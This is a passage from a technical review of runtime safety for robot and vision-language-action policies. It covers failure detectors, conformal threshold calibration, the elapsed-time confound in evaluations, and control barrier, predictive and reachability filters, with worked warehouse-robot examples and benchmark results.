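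The researchers then trained a monitor on labelled examples of the detector's own misses. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a sign of a possible miss. This raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. On unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches, paintings and bad weather, the monitor averaged 34.2 per cent, against 32.8 for one of the novelty scores. Training on the detector's misses evidently gives a large advantage on ordinary photographs, but much of it disappears when the images change. The photographs did not come from vehicles, so the exact percentages may not apply to a car.

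### Checking an action against every plausible state

A guardrail needs more than a warning that the camera is unreliable to decide whether a particular action is safe. A robot with a blurred camera may still be able to lift its arm safely, even if it should not drive. One way to decide is to use an uncertainty set, which contains every state consistent with the evidence. The guardrail allows an action only if every constraint holds in all of those states.

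In Or's formulation, each constraint is a function c(a, s) of the action a and the state s, which is zero or negative when the action satisfies the constraint. The guardrail finds the largest value that any constraint takes across the states in the set, and authorises the action only if that value is zero or less. If the set contains a single state, this is an ordinary constraint check.

For the warehouse robot, the constraint is that it must be able to stop within the clear floor ahead:

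stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin

With the delay, braking and margin given earlier, this comes to 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres at 1.2 metres per second.

Suppose the map shows 1.3 metres of clear floor. The constraint is stopping distance minus clearance, or 0.95 − 1.3 = −0.35, so the command passes. If a stack of boxes then hides the far part of the aisle, the sensors can confirm only the first 0.8 metres, so the uncertainty set includes every clearance from 0.8 to 1.3 metres. In the worst case the constraint is 0.95 − 0.8 = +0.15, and the same command fails.

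The guardrail could slow the robot and let it continue, since its stopping distance at 1.0 metre per second is 0.76 metres. The same formula covers old data. At the original speed, every extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.12 metres to the stopping distance, so an image 0.3 seconds older than the designers assumed would use up all the spare distance in the 1.3 metres of clearance. An error in the robot's own position also reduces the clearance. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) tested navigation with position drift that had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. An error of that size would by itself cut the clearance from 1.3 metres to 0.8.

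How well this check works depends on the set it uses. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which either bound the error in an estimate or convert the estimate into a set that should contain the true state. Engineers can use a method called conformal prediction to size such a set from measured past errors.

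*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies conformal prediction to obstacles that a robot detects as ellipsoids. For each calibration scene, where the obstacle's true outline is known, the method finds the smallest factor by which the ellipsoid must grow to cover the obstacle. Engineers then choose a factor large enough for most of these scenes, say 95 per cent, and apply it to new detections.

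The result holds only if new scenes resemble the calibration scenes, so a robot calibrated in a tidy warehouse has no such assurance in a cluttered one. Enlarging detected obstacles also doesn't help with an obstacle that the sensors missed, because there is no ellipsoid to enlarge. In the navigation tests with position drift, the simulated lidar also failed to register glass 18.8 per cent of the time. To cover an undetected glass door, the set has to treat unconfirmed space as possibly occupied, as the warehouse check does beyond 0.8 metres.

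### When the uncertainty set is too wide

Treating everything doubtful as dangerous can leave a robot with no permitted action. In the warehouse example, this happens once the reliable clearance falls to 0.2 metres. The fixed margin uses all of that clearance, so no forward speed passes the check and the robot freezes, even if the aisle is empty.

Using one error bound for every situation is part of the problem. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studied robots that follow one another by sight, and found that perception errors grew as the formation approached the edge of the field of view. A single bound was too wide when the view was good, which restricted movement, but could be too narrow near the edge. The paper calibrates separate bounds for different regions. This requires enough calibration data from each region, including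 the risky ones that robots normally avoid.

Kim, Chen and colleagues recommend that monitors describe uncertainty as a region in space. If the monitor reports only that perception is 70 per cent reliable, the guardrail has to restrict the robot everywhere. If it reports that the uncertainty is on the left side of the aisle, the robot can keep right. They also warn against letting each module deduct its own safety margin for the same possible error. Suppose the robot has 1.3 metres of clearance and three modules each deduct 0.4 metres. Only 0.1 metres remain and the robot cannot move, although it could have proceeded slowly after a single deduction.

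A stopped robot may also be unable to resolve the uncertainty that made it stop, because it has to move to see past the boxes. Designers can avoid some of these deadlocks by letting the robot creep. At 0.2 metres per second it needs only 0.26 metres of reliable clearance, so it can often edge forward until it has a reliable view of more of the aisle.

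## Monitoring whether the policy is failing

A robot with working sensors and an accurate state estimate can still do its job badly, for example when the policy closes the gripper beside a towel instead of on it. Checks on sensors and state can't catch this, so researchers have built detectors that estimate, during a task, whether the policy has failed or is about to. Most of them compute a failure score at every step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ mainly in what they compute the score from.

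### Signals of failure

Many detectors score novelty, as the out-of-distribution monitors for images do. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one called FAIL-Detect. It can work with several scores, of which logpZO was the most consistent. LogpZO uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. The score is the squared size of the network's output, which tends to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations. The method needs no examples of failure, which helps because failures vary widely. One policy for putting a square on a peg failed in several ways, including dropping the square, setting it down tilted and never picking it up.

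An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, so FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), also measures the policy's uncertainty. It samples several action chunks for the same observation and measures how much they vary. An unfamiliar scene is less worrying if the sampled actions are similar. The paper tested FIPER only on policies trained for a single task.

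Other detectors compare the policy's successive plans. A policy usually predicts a chunk of actions longer than the robot executes before the next query, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. If one chunk moves the gripper left over the next second and the following chunk moves it right over the same period, the policy may be failing. STAC, part of a 2024 monitoring system called Sentinel, samples a large batch of chunks at each step and compares their distribution with that of the previous batch. Xu and colleagues ran STAC with batches of 256, which took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In nearly all their simulated tests, STAC's alarm came, on average, after a successful run would have finished.

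*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sampling by comparing the single chunks the policy produces anyway. It divides the disagreement by how far the gripper is due to move, so a centimetre of disagreement counts for more during careful placement than during a fast swing. It also smooths the result over time, because a policy may change its plan once for a good reason. It combines this with a novelty score from the last layer of the policy's network, and raises an alarm if either score is too high. The whole detector adds about 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes to compute a chunk.

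The consistency and novelty scores detect different failures. Jerky motion produces inconsistent chunks, but a robot that keeps retrying the same grasp may be perfectly consistent, in which case only the novelty score detects the failure. Combining the scores can make detection worse than using one alone. On a real kitchen task with π0.5, the consistency score reached 0.99 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, while the novelty score reached 0.62 and the combination 0.74.

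A policy's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network, can also reveal failure. SAFE, a 2025 detector, trains a classifier on activations from successful and failed runs. The training labels give only the outcome of the whole run, so labelling every step of a failed run as failure can mislabel steps that went well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* gives the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly but fails to put it in a bowl, where the good grasp would be labelled as failure. Hide-and-Seek instead trains its detector so that the highest failure score in a failed run exceeds the highest in a successful one. It then sharpens the contrast between the moments before and after the score's steepest rise. With OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, its balanced accuracy on unfamiliar simulated tasks was 0.834, compared with 0.775 for the better version of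 SAFE. Using activations makes a monitor less independent of the policy, a drawback discussed in the section on combining the functions.

Some monitors use a separate vision-language model as a judge. Sentinel does this alongside STAC. Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned from videos of successful and failed robot runs to estimate how far a task has progressed. Such a judge can compare the robot's actions with its instructions, but it is slow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested a judge that took 2.3 seconds per step, during which the warehouse robot would travel 2.8 metres. The judge was also less accurate than the paper's own detector, which took a thousandth of a second.

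All these signals describe the present or the recent past. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what the proposed action will lead to.

### AUROC and detection time

Researchers often compare failure scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to failure has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that successful runs tend to score higher than failed ones.

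Researchers usually represent a whole run by its highest score. They can also compare individual moments, but then someone has to mark when each failure began. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so it doesn't show when an alarm would go off.

Detection time is when the score first exceeds a chosen threshold, often expressed as a fraction of the run. Papers average it in different ways. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) averages over detected failures only, so a detector that catches just the quickest and most obvious failures can look fast. Liu and colleagues count each missed failure as detected at the end of the run, which removes this advantage.

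### A linear progress probe

Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected that a VLA model's activations encode how far the robot has progressed in its task. If so, a very simple program could read the robot's progress from them and raise an alarm when it falls behind.

To build the probe, they pass successful demonstrations through the policy and, at every step, average the activations of one layer into a single list of numbers. They label each step with the share of the run still remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, which can be calculated from the length of the recording without labelling by hand. Ordinary linear regression then fits one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant, to predict the label. The probe has about 2,000 parameters.

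During operation, the policy computes the activations anyway. The probe converts them into an estimate of the share remaining, and the monitor compares this with the share that would remain in a typical successful run:

score = decoded share remaining − (1 − elapsed time / average length of a successful run)

Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the robot missed its grasp and is still hovering over the object, the probe might decode that 0.6 of the task remains. The score is then 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, which is above a threshold of 0.2, so the monitor raises an alarm. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

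The main test used π0.5 on six tasks from VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful demonstrations and evaluated it on 600 runs, half of which failed. For the test on unseen tasks, they trained the monitors on three tasks, evaluated them on the other three, and averaged the results over all 20 ways of dividing the six. They did not include Robometer in this test.

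| Monitor | Needs failed runs for training | AUROC for whole runs, all tasks | Whole runs, unseen tasks | Single moments, all tasks | Single moments, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.866 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.803 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | – | 0.830 | – |
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.794 |
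| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | No | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| FIPER, novelty part | No | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.850 | 0.557 |
| FIPER, action part | No | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| STAC | No | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.442 | 0.434 |

The novelty scores again do worst on new tasks, where everything is novel whether or not the policy can handle it. The probe's performance barely changes, and it matches SAFE-MLP on these tasks without needing any failed runs. It takes 0.026 milliseconds per step, compared with 550 for Robometer.

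The probe is much weaker on single moments. When the monitors have trained on all six tasks, only STAC scores lower. This is probably because a robot that has just dropped something isn't yet behind schedule. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the probe caught none of the failures in the first quarter of the run, 19 per cent by halfway and 64 per cent by the end. SAFE-LSTM caught 72 per cent by the end, and caught them somewhat earlier on average.

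Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the probe on a real arm, with 20 runs of each of six tasks. For single moments, it scored between 0.66 and 0.92 on five tasks but 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, where a spill takes up only a small part of the image. They report an average of 0.78, although the six task scores average 0.72. The probe scored 0.84 on the coffee-bean task when they left that task out of its training. With so few runs per task, none of these individual figures is very reliable.

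### Setting the threshold

Engineers turn a score into an alarm by setting a threshold, often by conformal calibration on successful runs that they kept out of training. In its simplest form, they record the highest score in each of 99 such runs and rank these scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, they set the threshold at the 95th score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold.

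Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the gripper touches an object, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes with time. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin just wide enough to keep the chosen share of calibration runs below the threshold throughout. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because some of their tasks vary too much in length to line the runs up.

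The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score made of random numbers would pass the same calibration, flag 5 per cent of successful runs, and catch about 5 per cent of failures. The guarantee is also an average across successful runs, so some kinds of task can have many more false alarms than others.

As with the conformal bounds on obstacles, the new case has to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. Xu and colleagues broke this condition on purpose. They had a two-armed robot fold a towel that started crumpled next to an unfamiliar blue spatula, and wipe up a spill with a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. With thresholds from the original conditions, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions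 helped, but someone has to collect these runs before the monitor is useful there. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked after the team moved a camera up by 10 centimetres partway through the run.

The monitor's design can also break the guarantee. If engineers calibrate each moment separately at 5 per cent, a successful run can trigger a false alarm at every step. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. Similarly, if either of two scores can trigger the alarm and each has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues state this limit for ReAP, and add that their way of estimating the threshold gives no exact guarantee for a finite number of calibration runs.

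### ReAP: a detector and a predictor

ReAP has two parts that share one measure of risk. The detector estimates whether the current scene looks like a failure, and the predictor estimates whether the scene will look like one after the proposed action.

The detector uses image features from the vision model DINOv2. A trained network condenses these into a short list of numbers describing the scene, and a final layer turns the list into a risk between 0 and 1. The training data includes successful and failed runs, labeled only by outcome. Every image from a successful run gets a target of 0. In a failed run, the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, because the early images usually look normal.

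Liu and colleagues then freeze the detector and train the predictor. The predictor takes the detector's description of the current scene and the start of the proposed action chunk, usually ten actions, and predicts the detector's description of the scene after those actions. During training, they compare this prediction with the detector's description of the image the camera actually recorded at that point. The detector's final layer converts the predicted description into a risk on the same scale as before.

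The detector checks every new image, and the predictor checks each chunk before the robot executes it. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. In one failed run, the gripper rotated too far while grasping. The predictor triggered an alarm, but the detector's risk stayed below its threshold throughout.

The predictor uses the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues replaced each proposed action chunk with one from another run of the same task, a score that rewards early and accurate alarms fell from 0.683 to 0.618. When they retrained the predictor with every action set to zero, the score fell to 0.520.

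They tested the full monitor on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, with OpenVLA and with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. On the same combined score, ReAP reached 0.701 with OpenVLA and 0.780 with π0, compared with 0.622 and 0.758 for SAFE-MLP, the best of the other monitors in both cases. The table breaks these scores into their components. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracy and the number of failures caught. All results are averages over five threshold settings.

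| Policy | Monitor | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Average detection time, misses counted as 1 | Average alarm relative to the start of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 0.33 | 8% of the run before |
| OpenVLA | SAFE-MLP | 49% | 12% | 0.64 | 5% after |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 0.81 | 49% after |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 0.40 | 5% before |
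| π0 | SAFE-MLP | 84% | 11% | 0.38 | 2% after |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 0.52 | 18% after |

With OpenVLA, ReAP catches far more failures than SAFE-MLP and catches them earlier, but it interrupts more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. With π0, it catches slightly fewer failures than SAFE-MLP and raises about half as many false alarms. The combined score improves with OpenVLA because ReAP catches more failures, and with π0 because it raises fewer false alarms, a difference that matters to an operator who has to respond to every alarm. The last column covers only the failures each monitor caught, and a vision-language model estimated when each failure began.

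Liu and colleagues recorded 40 test runs for each of three tasks on a real two-armed robot running π0.5. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. These were the best or joint best results on each task, although SAFE-MLP had a better combined score for folding cloth. The detector took 10 milliseconds per image, and the predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. The robot did not respond to the alarms, so the runs don't show whether acting on them would have prevented failures.

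ReAP did not transfer well to new tasks. When trained on seven of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other three, it had a balanced accuracy of only 0.68, even though the team had set the thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks. Its accuracy was slightly higher than the next best monitor's.

### How much of this could a clock do?

In most robot tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until the time limit. Failed runs are therefore longer, and any alarm that goes off late enough will flag them without flagging successful runs.

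In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well elapsed time alone detects failure by replacing the failure score with a count of steps. They calibrated this clock in the same way as the detectors, and it used no camera or other sensor. On PushT, a simulated pushing task, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. It matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks in FIPER's own tests. The researchers then ran 816 new episodes with another VLA model, GR00T N1.7. The clock did no better than guessing when every run lasted equally long, but its balanced accuracy was 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

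A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment. On PushT, FIPER's balanced accuracy a quarter of the way to the time limit was 0.533, barely above chance. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same effect in a monitor that checks whether successive action chunks agree. The monitor's AUROC fell from a perfect 1.000 over whole runs to 0.629 when the test covered only the first five times the policy planned, and the lower figure was too uncertain to distinguish from guessing.

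This casts some doubt on the whole-run results for the progress probe. The probe's score includes elapsed time, so it rises every second even when the decoded progress stays the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the probe with a clock, and part of its 0.909 may come from the length of the runs. Measures that penalise late alarms protect better against this problem. On these measures, the clock never significantly outperformed FIPER and did clearly worse on two tasks.

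Elapsed time is still useful evidence, since a robot that should have finished a minute ago is probably stuck, but a simple timer can detect that. A learned monitor is worth adding only if it warns earlier, and there is little evidence that it does. In a further test on two tasks, Li and colleagues added an image-based score to a monitor that already used elapsed time and the robot's state and actions. AUROC rose by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a worthwhile gain. They tested only one fairly simple image score, so a trained predictor such as ReAP's might add more.

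### Failures that alarms miss or catch too late

An accurate alarm can still come too late to prevent damage. Xu and colleagues show that FAIL-Detect's score jumps when a square slips from the gripper and when a robot drops a hammer while passing it from one arm to the other. They rightly take this as a sign that the score tracks real events, but if the object were a glass, the alarm would come as it fell. A robot that only needs to stop moving can use a later alarm than one that has to put something down first.

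A monitor can also flag a slow run as a failure. In the 20-second example, a careful run that will take 30 seconds still has half its work left after 15 seconds. The progress probe's score is then 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, above the threshold of 0.2, even though nothing has gone wrong. Xu and colleagues found that successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jittery, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. That may be right on a packing line, but the owner of a household robot would want it to take its time with a wet plate.

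Confident mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose someone asks for a spoon and the robot smoothly fetches a fork. The scene is familiar, successive action chunks agree, and the task appears to be progressing normally. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that ignores its instruction or confidently stops, and they suggest adding a vision-language judge, which could at least compare the fork with the request. But such a judge would not catch every failure, since Liu and colleagues found that Robometer gave fairly high progress scores to some failed runs.

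The most serious limitation of all these detectors is that they predict whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. A robot that slams a cupboard door while putting a cup in the right place counts as a success, while one that misses a block and closes its gripper on air counts as a failure even though it does no harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety limits, such as a maximum contact force, to existing simulated benchmarks. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of their runs on LIBERO, the benchmark family that includes LIBERO-10, yet 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, another household benchmark, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs broke at least one safety limit.

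Conformal calibration can make a failure monitor more likely to miss unsafe behavior. Engineers calibrate on successful runs, and if a third of those involve excessive force, excessive force will fall within the threshold for normal behavior. The robot needs separate checks on force, speed and distance that apply whether or not the task is going well, because better failure prediction won't fix this problem.

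## Checking motions against physical limits

Physical limits on a robot's motion set how far and how fast each joint may turn, where the gripper or vehicle may go, how hard it may push, and how close it may come to other objects. Engineers can check a proposed command against these limits with several techniques, which differ in what they require in advance.

| Technique | What it does with a bad command | What engineers must know in advance |
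|---|---|---|
| Limit check | Trims or rejects it | The limits |
| Projection | Substitutes the nearest command that satisfies every constraint | Each constraint as a formula in the action and the state |
| Control barrier function | Does the same, with a constraint that tightens as the robot nears the edge of the safe set | A function describing the safe set, how commands change the state, and what the motors and brakes can do |
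| Reachability or predictive filter | Replaces it if no safe way to continue would remain | The failure states and a model accurate over a whole manoeuvre; a predictive filter also needs a backup controller |
| Shield | Removes it from the list of available actions | A finite list of states and where each action leads |

### Limit checks and projection

The simplest check compares one number with a limit. If an arm's elbow can turn to 150 degrees and the policy commands 160, the check rejects the command or reduces it to 150. A workspace limit restricts the gripper's position, for example by keeping it above the table. If the policy commands joint angles, the check first calculates where they would put the gripper.

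Force is harder to check in advance because it depends on what the robot touches. Many arm controllers act like a spring that pulls the gripper towards its target. If the spring has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and the target lies 2 centimetres inside a tabletop, the gripper presses on the table with 10 newtons. A check can reduce this force by moving the target closer to the surface, but this requires knowing the surface's position. A force sensor provides a second check, but only after contact.

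Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of limiting a command. Hard clamping leaves commands within the limits unchanged and moves all others to the nearest limit. Smooth clamping reduces commands gradually as they approach the limit, which avoids an abrupt change in behaviour there but also alters acceptable commands. With a limit of 1, one of their smooth functions turns a command of 0.5 into 0.46.

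Trimming can also change the direction of travel. Suppose a policy moves a gripper forwards at 2 metres per second and left at 1, and the limit in each direction is 1. Trimming each number separately gives 1 and 1, so the gripper moves 45 degrees left of straight ahead instead of 27, and could hit something the original motion would have avoided. Halving both speeds would keep the direction.

Projection handles several constraints together by choosing, from the commands that satisfy them all, the one closest to the policy's command. Engineers must define "closest", for instance by deciding how many degrees of rotation count as much as a centimetre of movement. The closest permitted command isn't always the best one for the task. For example, the veering gripper above received the closest permitted command by the usual measure of distance.

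Both techniques would still accept the state of the car speeding towards a wall two feet away if their constraints describe only the present moment.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function also limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

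rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, explain that a rule applying only at the edge would be impractical because the edge has no volume. A robot controlled in short steps could jump across it.

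Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.4 metres from a stationary obstacle at distance d. Then h = d − 0.4. Driving towards the obstacle at speed v makes h fall at the rate v. If α is simply a constant multiplied by h, the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.4)

With α = 1 per second, a command of 1.2 metres per second passes unchanged until the robot is 1.6 metres away. At 1.2 metres, the limit is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the filter cuts the command to 0.8 metres per second. The limit falls to 0.3 metres per second at a distance of 0.7 metres and to zero at 0.4 metres.

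The constant α must be small enough for the brakes. A robot that follows this limit exactly has to decelerate at α × v, which is 1.2 metres per second squared at first. The warehouse robot from earlier sections can brake at up to 1.6 metres per second squared. With α = 3, the filter would not start slowing the robot until it was 0.8 metres away, and the robot would then need to brake at 3.6 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can deliver.

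Real robots move in several directions at once, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each control step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here u is the command the robot will execute and u_policy is the one the policy proposed. For many machines the constraint is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program that computers solve in milliseconds or less. In the example, suppose the policy also commands 0.5 metres per second to the left. Moving left doesn't bring the robot closer to an obstacle straight ahead, so the filter cuts only the forward speed.

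Some machines take acceleration commands. Acceleration affects the distance only through the speed, so the condition above contains no command for the filter to limit. The usual solution is a higher-order barrier function, which treats the unused part of the speed limit, α(d − 0.4) − v, as a second quantity that must not fall too fast. With both constants at 1 per second, this gives

acceleration ≤ −v + (d − 0.4 − v)

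At 1.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the right-hand side is −0.8, so the robot has to brake at 0.8 metres per second squared. If it is moving at only 0.3 metres per second, it may still accelerate at up to 0.2 metres per second squared.

Calculating these derivatives by hand becomes tedious for complicated machines. Ravaioli and colleagues' software does this automatically, but engineers must still supply the constraints, a model of the machine and the limits on its commands.

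### Looking ahead

A barrier function works only if someone has found a suitable h. Reachability analysis can compute one by working backwards from failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, state the central equation as

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where ℓ(s) is the margin to failure in state s, negative once the robot has failed, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The warehouse robot needs 0.45 metres to brake from 1.2 metres per second, ignoring its reaction time. If it must stay 0.4 metres from an obstacle, V turns negative at 0.85 metres.

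Computing V exactly is practical only for simple machines. If a car is described by two position coordinates and a heading, a grid with 100 values for each quantity has a million cells. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so the same kind of grid would need 10²⁸ cells.

A predictive filter avoids this by checking only the current situation. At each control step, it simulates one step of the proposed command followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. It accepts the command if the simulation stays within the limits and ends in a state that engineers have already shown to be safe.

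Suppose the robot drives at 1.2 metres per second, the control step is 0.1 seconds, and the obstacle is 1 metre away. After one more step the robot would be 0.88 metres from the obstacle, and braking then would stop it 0.43 metres away, so the filter accepts the command. After the next step it would be 0.76 metres away and braking would stop it at 0.31 metres, so the filter rejects the command and brakes. The barrier filter started slowing the robot at 1.6 metres. The predictive filter allows full speed until almost the last moment, which saves time but relies much more on an accurate model of the brakes.

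### Shielding for discrete actions

Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as forward, left, right and wait. A filter can't adjust "left" to make it slightly safer, so a shield removes unsafe actions from the list or replaces an unsafe choice with a permitted one.

Engineers can build a shield by marking all the failure states, then marking every state in which all available actions lead to a marked one. They repeat the second step until no more states qualify. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that leads into a marked state. Suppose a robot that cannot reverse reaches the entrance to a dead-end aisle with a forklift close behind. Entering the aisle causes no immediate collision, but once inside, the robot cannot get out of the forklift's way, so the shield blocks it from entering.

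This is the reachability calculation with a finite number of states, so the list of states limits its accuracy. If each state covers half a metre of floor and a box covers any part of that, the shield has to treat the whole half metre as occupied.

### A barrier filter on a VLA model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier filter called AEGIS to π0.5 without retraining the policy. At the start, a vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and a detector finds it in the camera image. The program uses depth measurements to locate points on the object's surface, then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step and changes only commands that would break the barrier condition.

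They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the approach, covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and updating the obstacle's position from camera images every five control steps. Agarwal counts a collision when the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre beyond any movement the simulation gave it.

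| Test | Filter on π0.5 | Episodes with a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | None | 82.9% | 57.8% | – |
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | AEGIS | 31.1% | 67.5% | – |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | Five ellipsoids | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

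Each filter prevented more than half of the collisions in its own tests, with little or no average loss in task success. In Hu and colleagues' test, average success rose, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The remaining collisions came from errors in identifying, locating and measuring the obstacle, and from parts of the arm that AEGIS does not guard. Agarwal found that guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced the rate of collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3 to 25.2 per cent. Even when the system had the obstacle's exact shape and position, which no real robot has, the rate was 14.4 per cent. Better perception would help but would not prevent every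 collision.

A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with Agarwal's filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. The sample is small, but the differences are in the same direction as in the simulations.

A filter that prevents collisions can also make the arm fail its task. In simulation with still obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent with the filter. Hu and colleagues observed that one cause was the filter sometimes lifting the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically. The policy also cannot respond to a correction until it computes its next action chunk.

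*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) may avoid this problem by applying barrier constraints while the policy is still generating its actions. The later parts of an action chunk could then reflect the constraint, but the check would no longer be fully separate from the policy.

### Hazards without a formula

Engineers can write a formula for the distance to a box, but it is harder to write one for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. Nakamura and colleagues therefore apply reachability analysis inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the outcome of each action. It does so by condensing camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicting how these numbers will change.

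To build the filter, researchers first train the world model on recorded robot motions, including some that end in failure. People label the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table, and a classifier learns to recognise failure from the latent state. Reinforcement learning then uses the world model's predictions to estimate V and to train a safety policy to keep V as high as possible. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If V for that state is at or below a small positive threshold, the safety policy takes over.

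The team first used a simulated car with three steering options, for which they could calculate the right answer exactly. Starting from 250 states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it in 240, and a policy trained on the car's true position and heading did so in 246.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the share that succeeded safely from 64 to 80 per cent. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the fallen blocks until step 28.

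They then had a real Franka arm lift an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations with the bag sealed, so it grasped the bag at the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell. With a policy that already grasped the bag properly, the filter made no difference to the number of spills.

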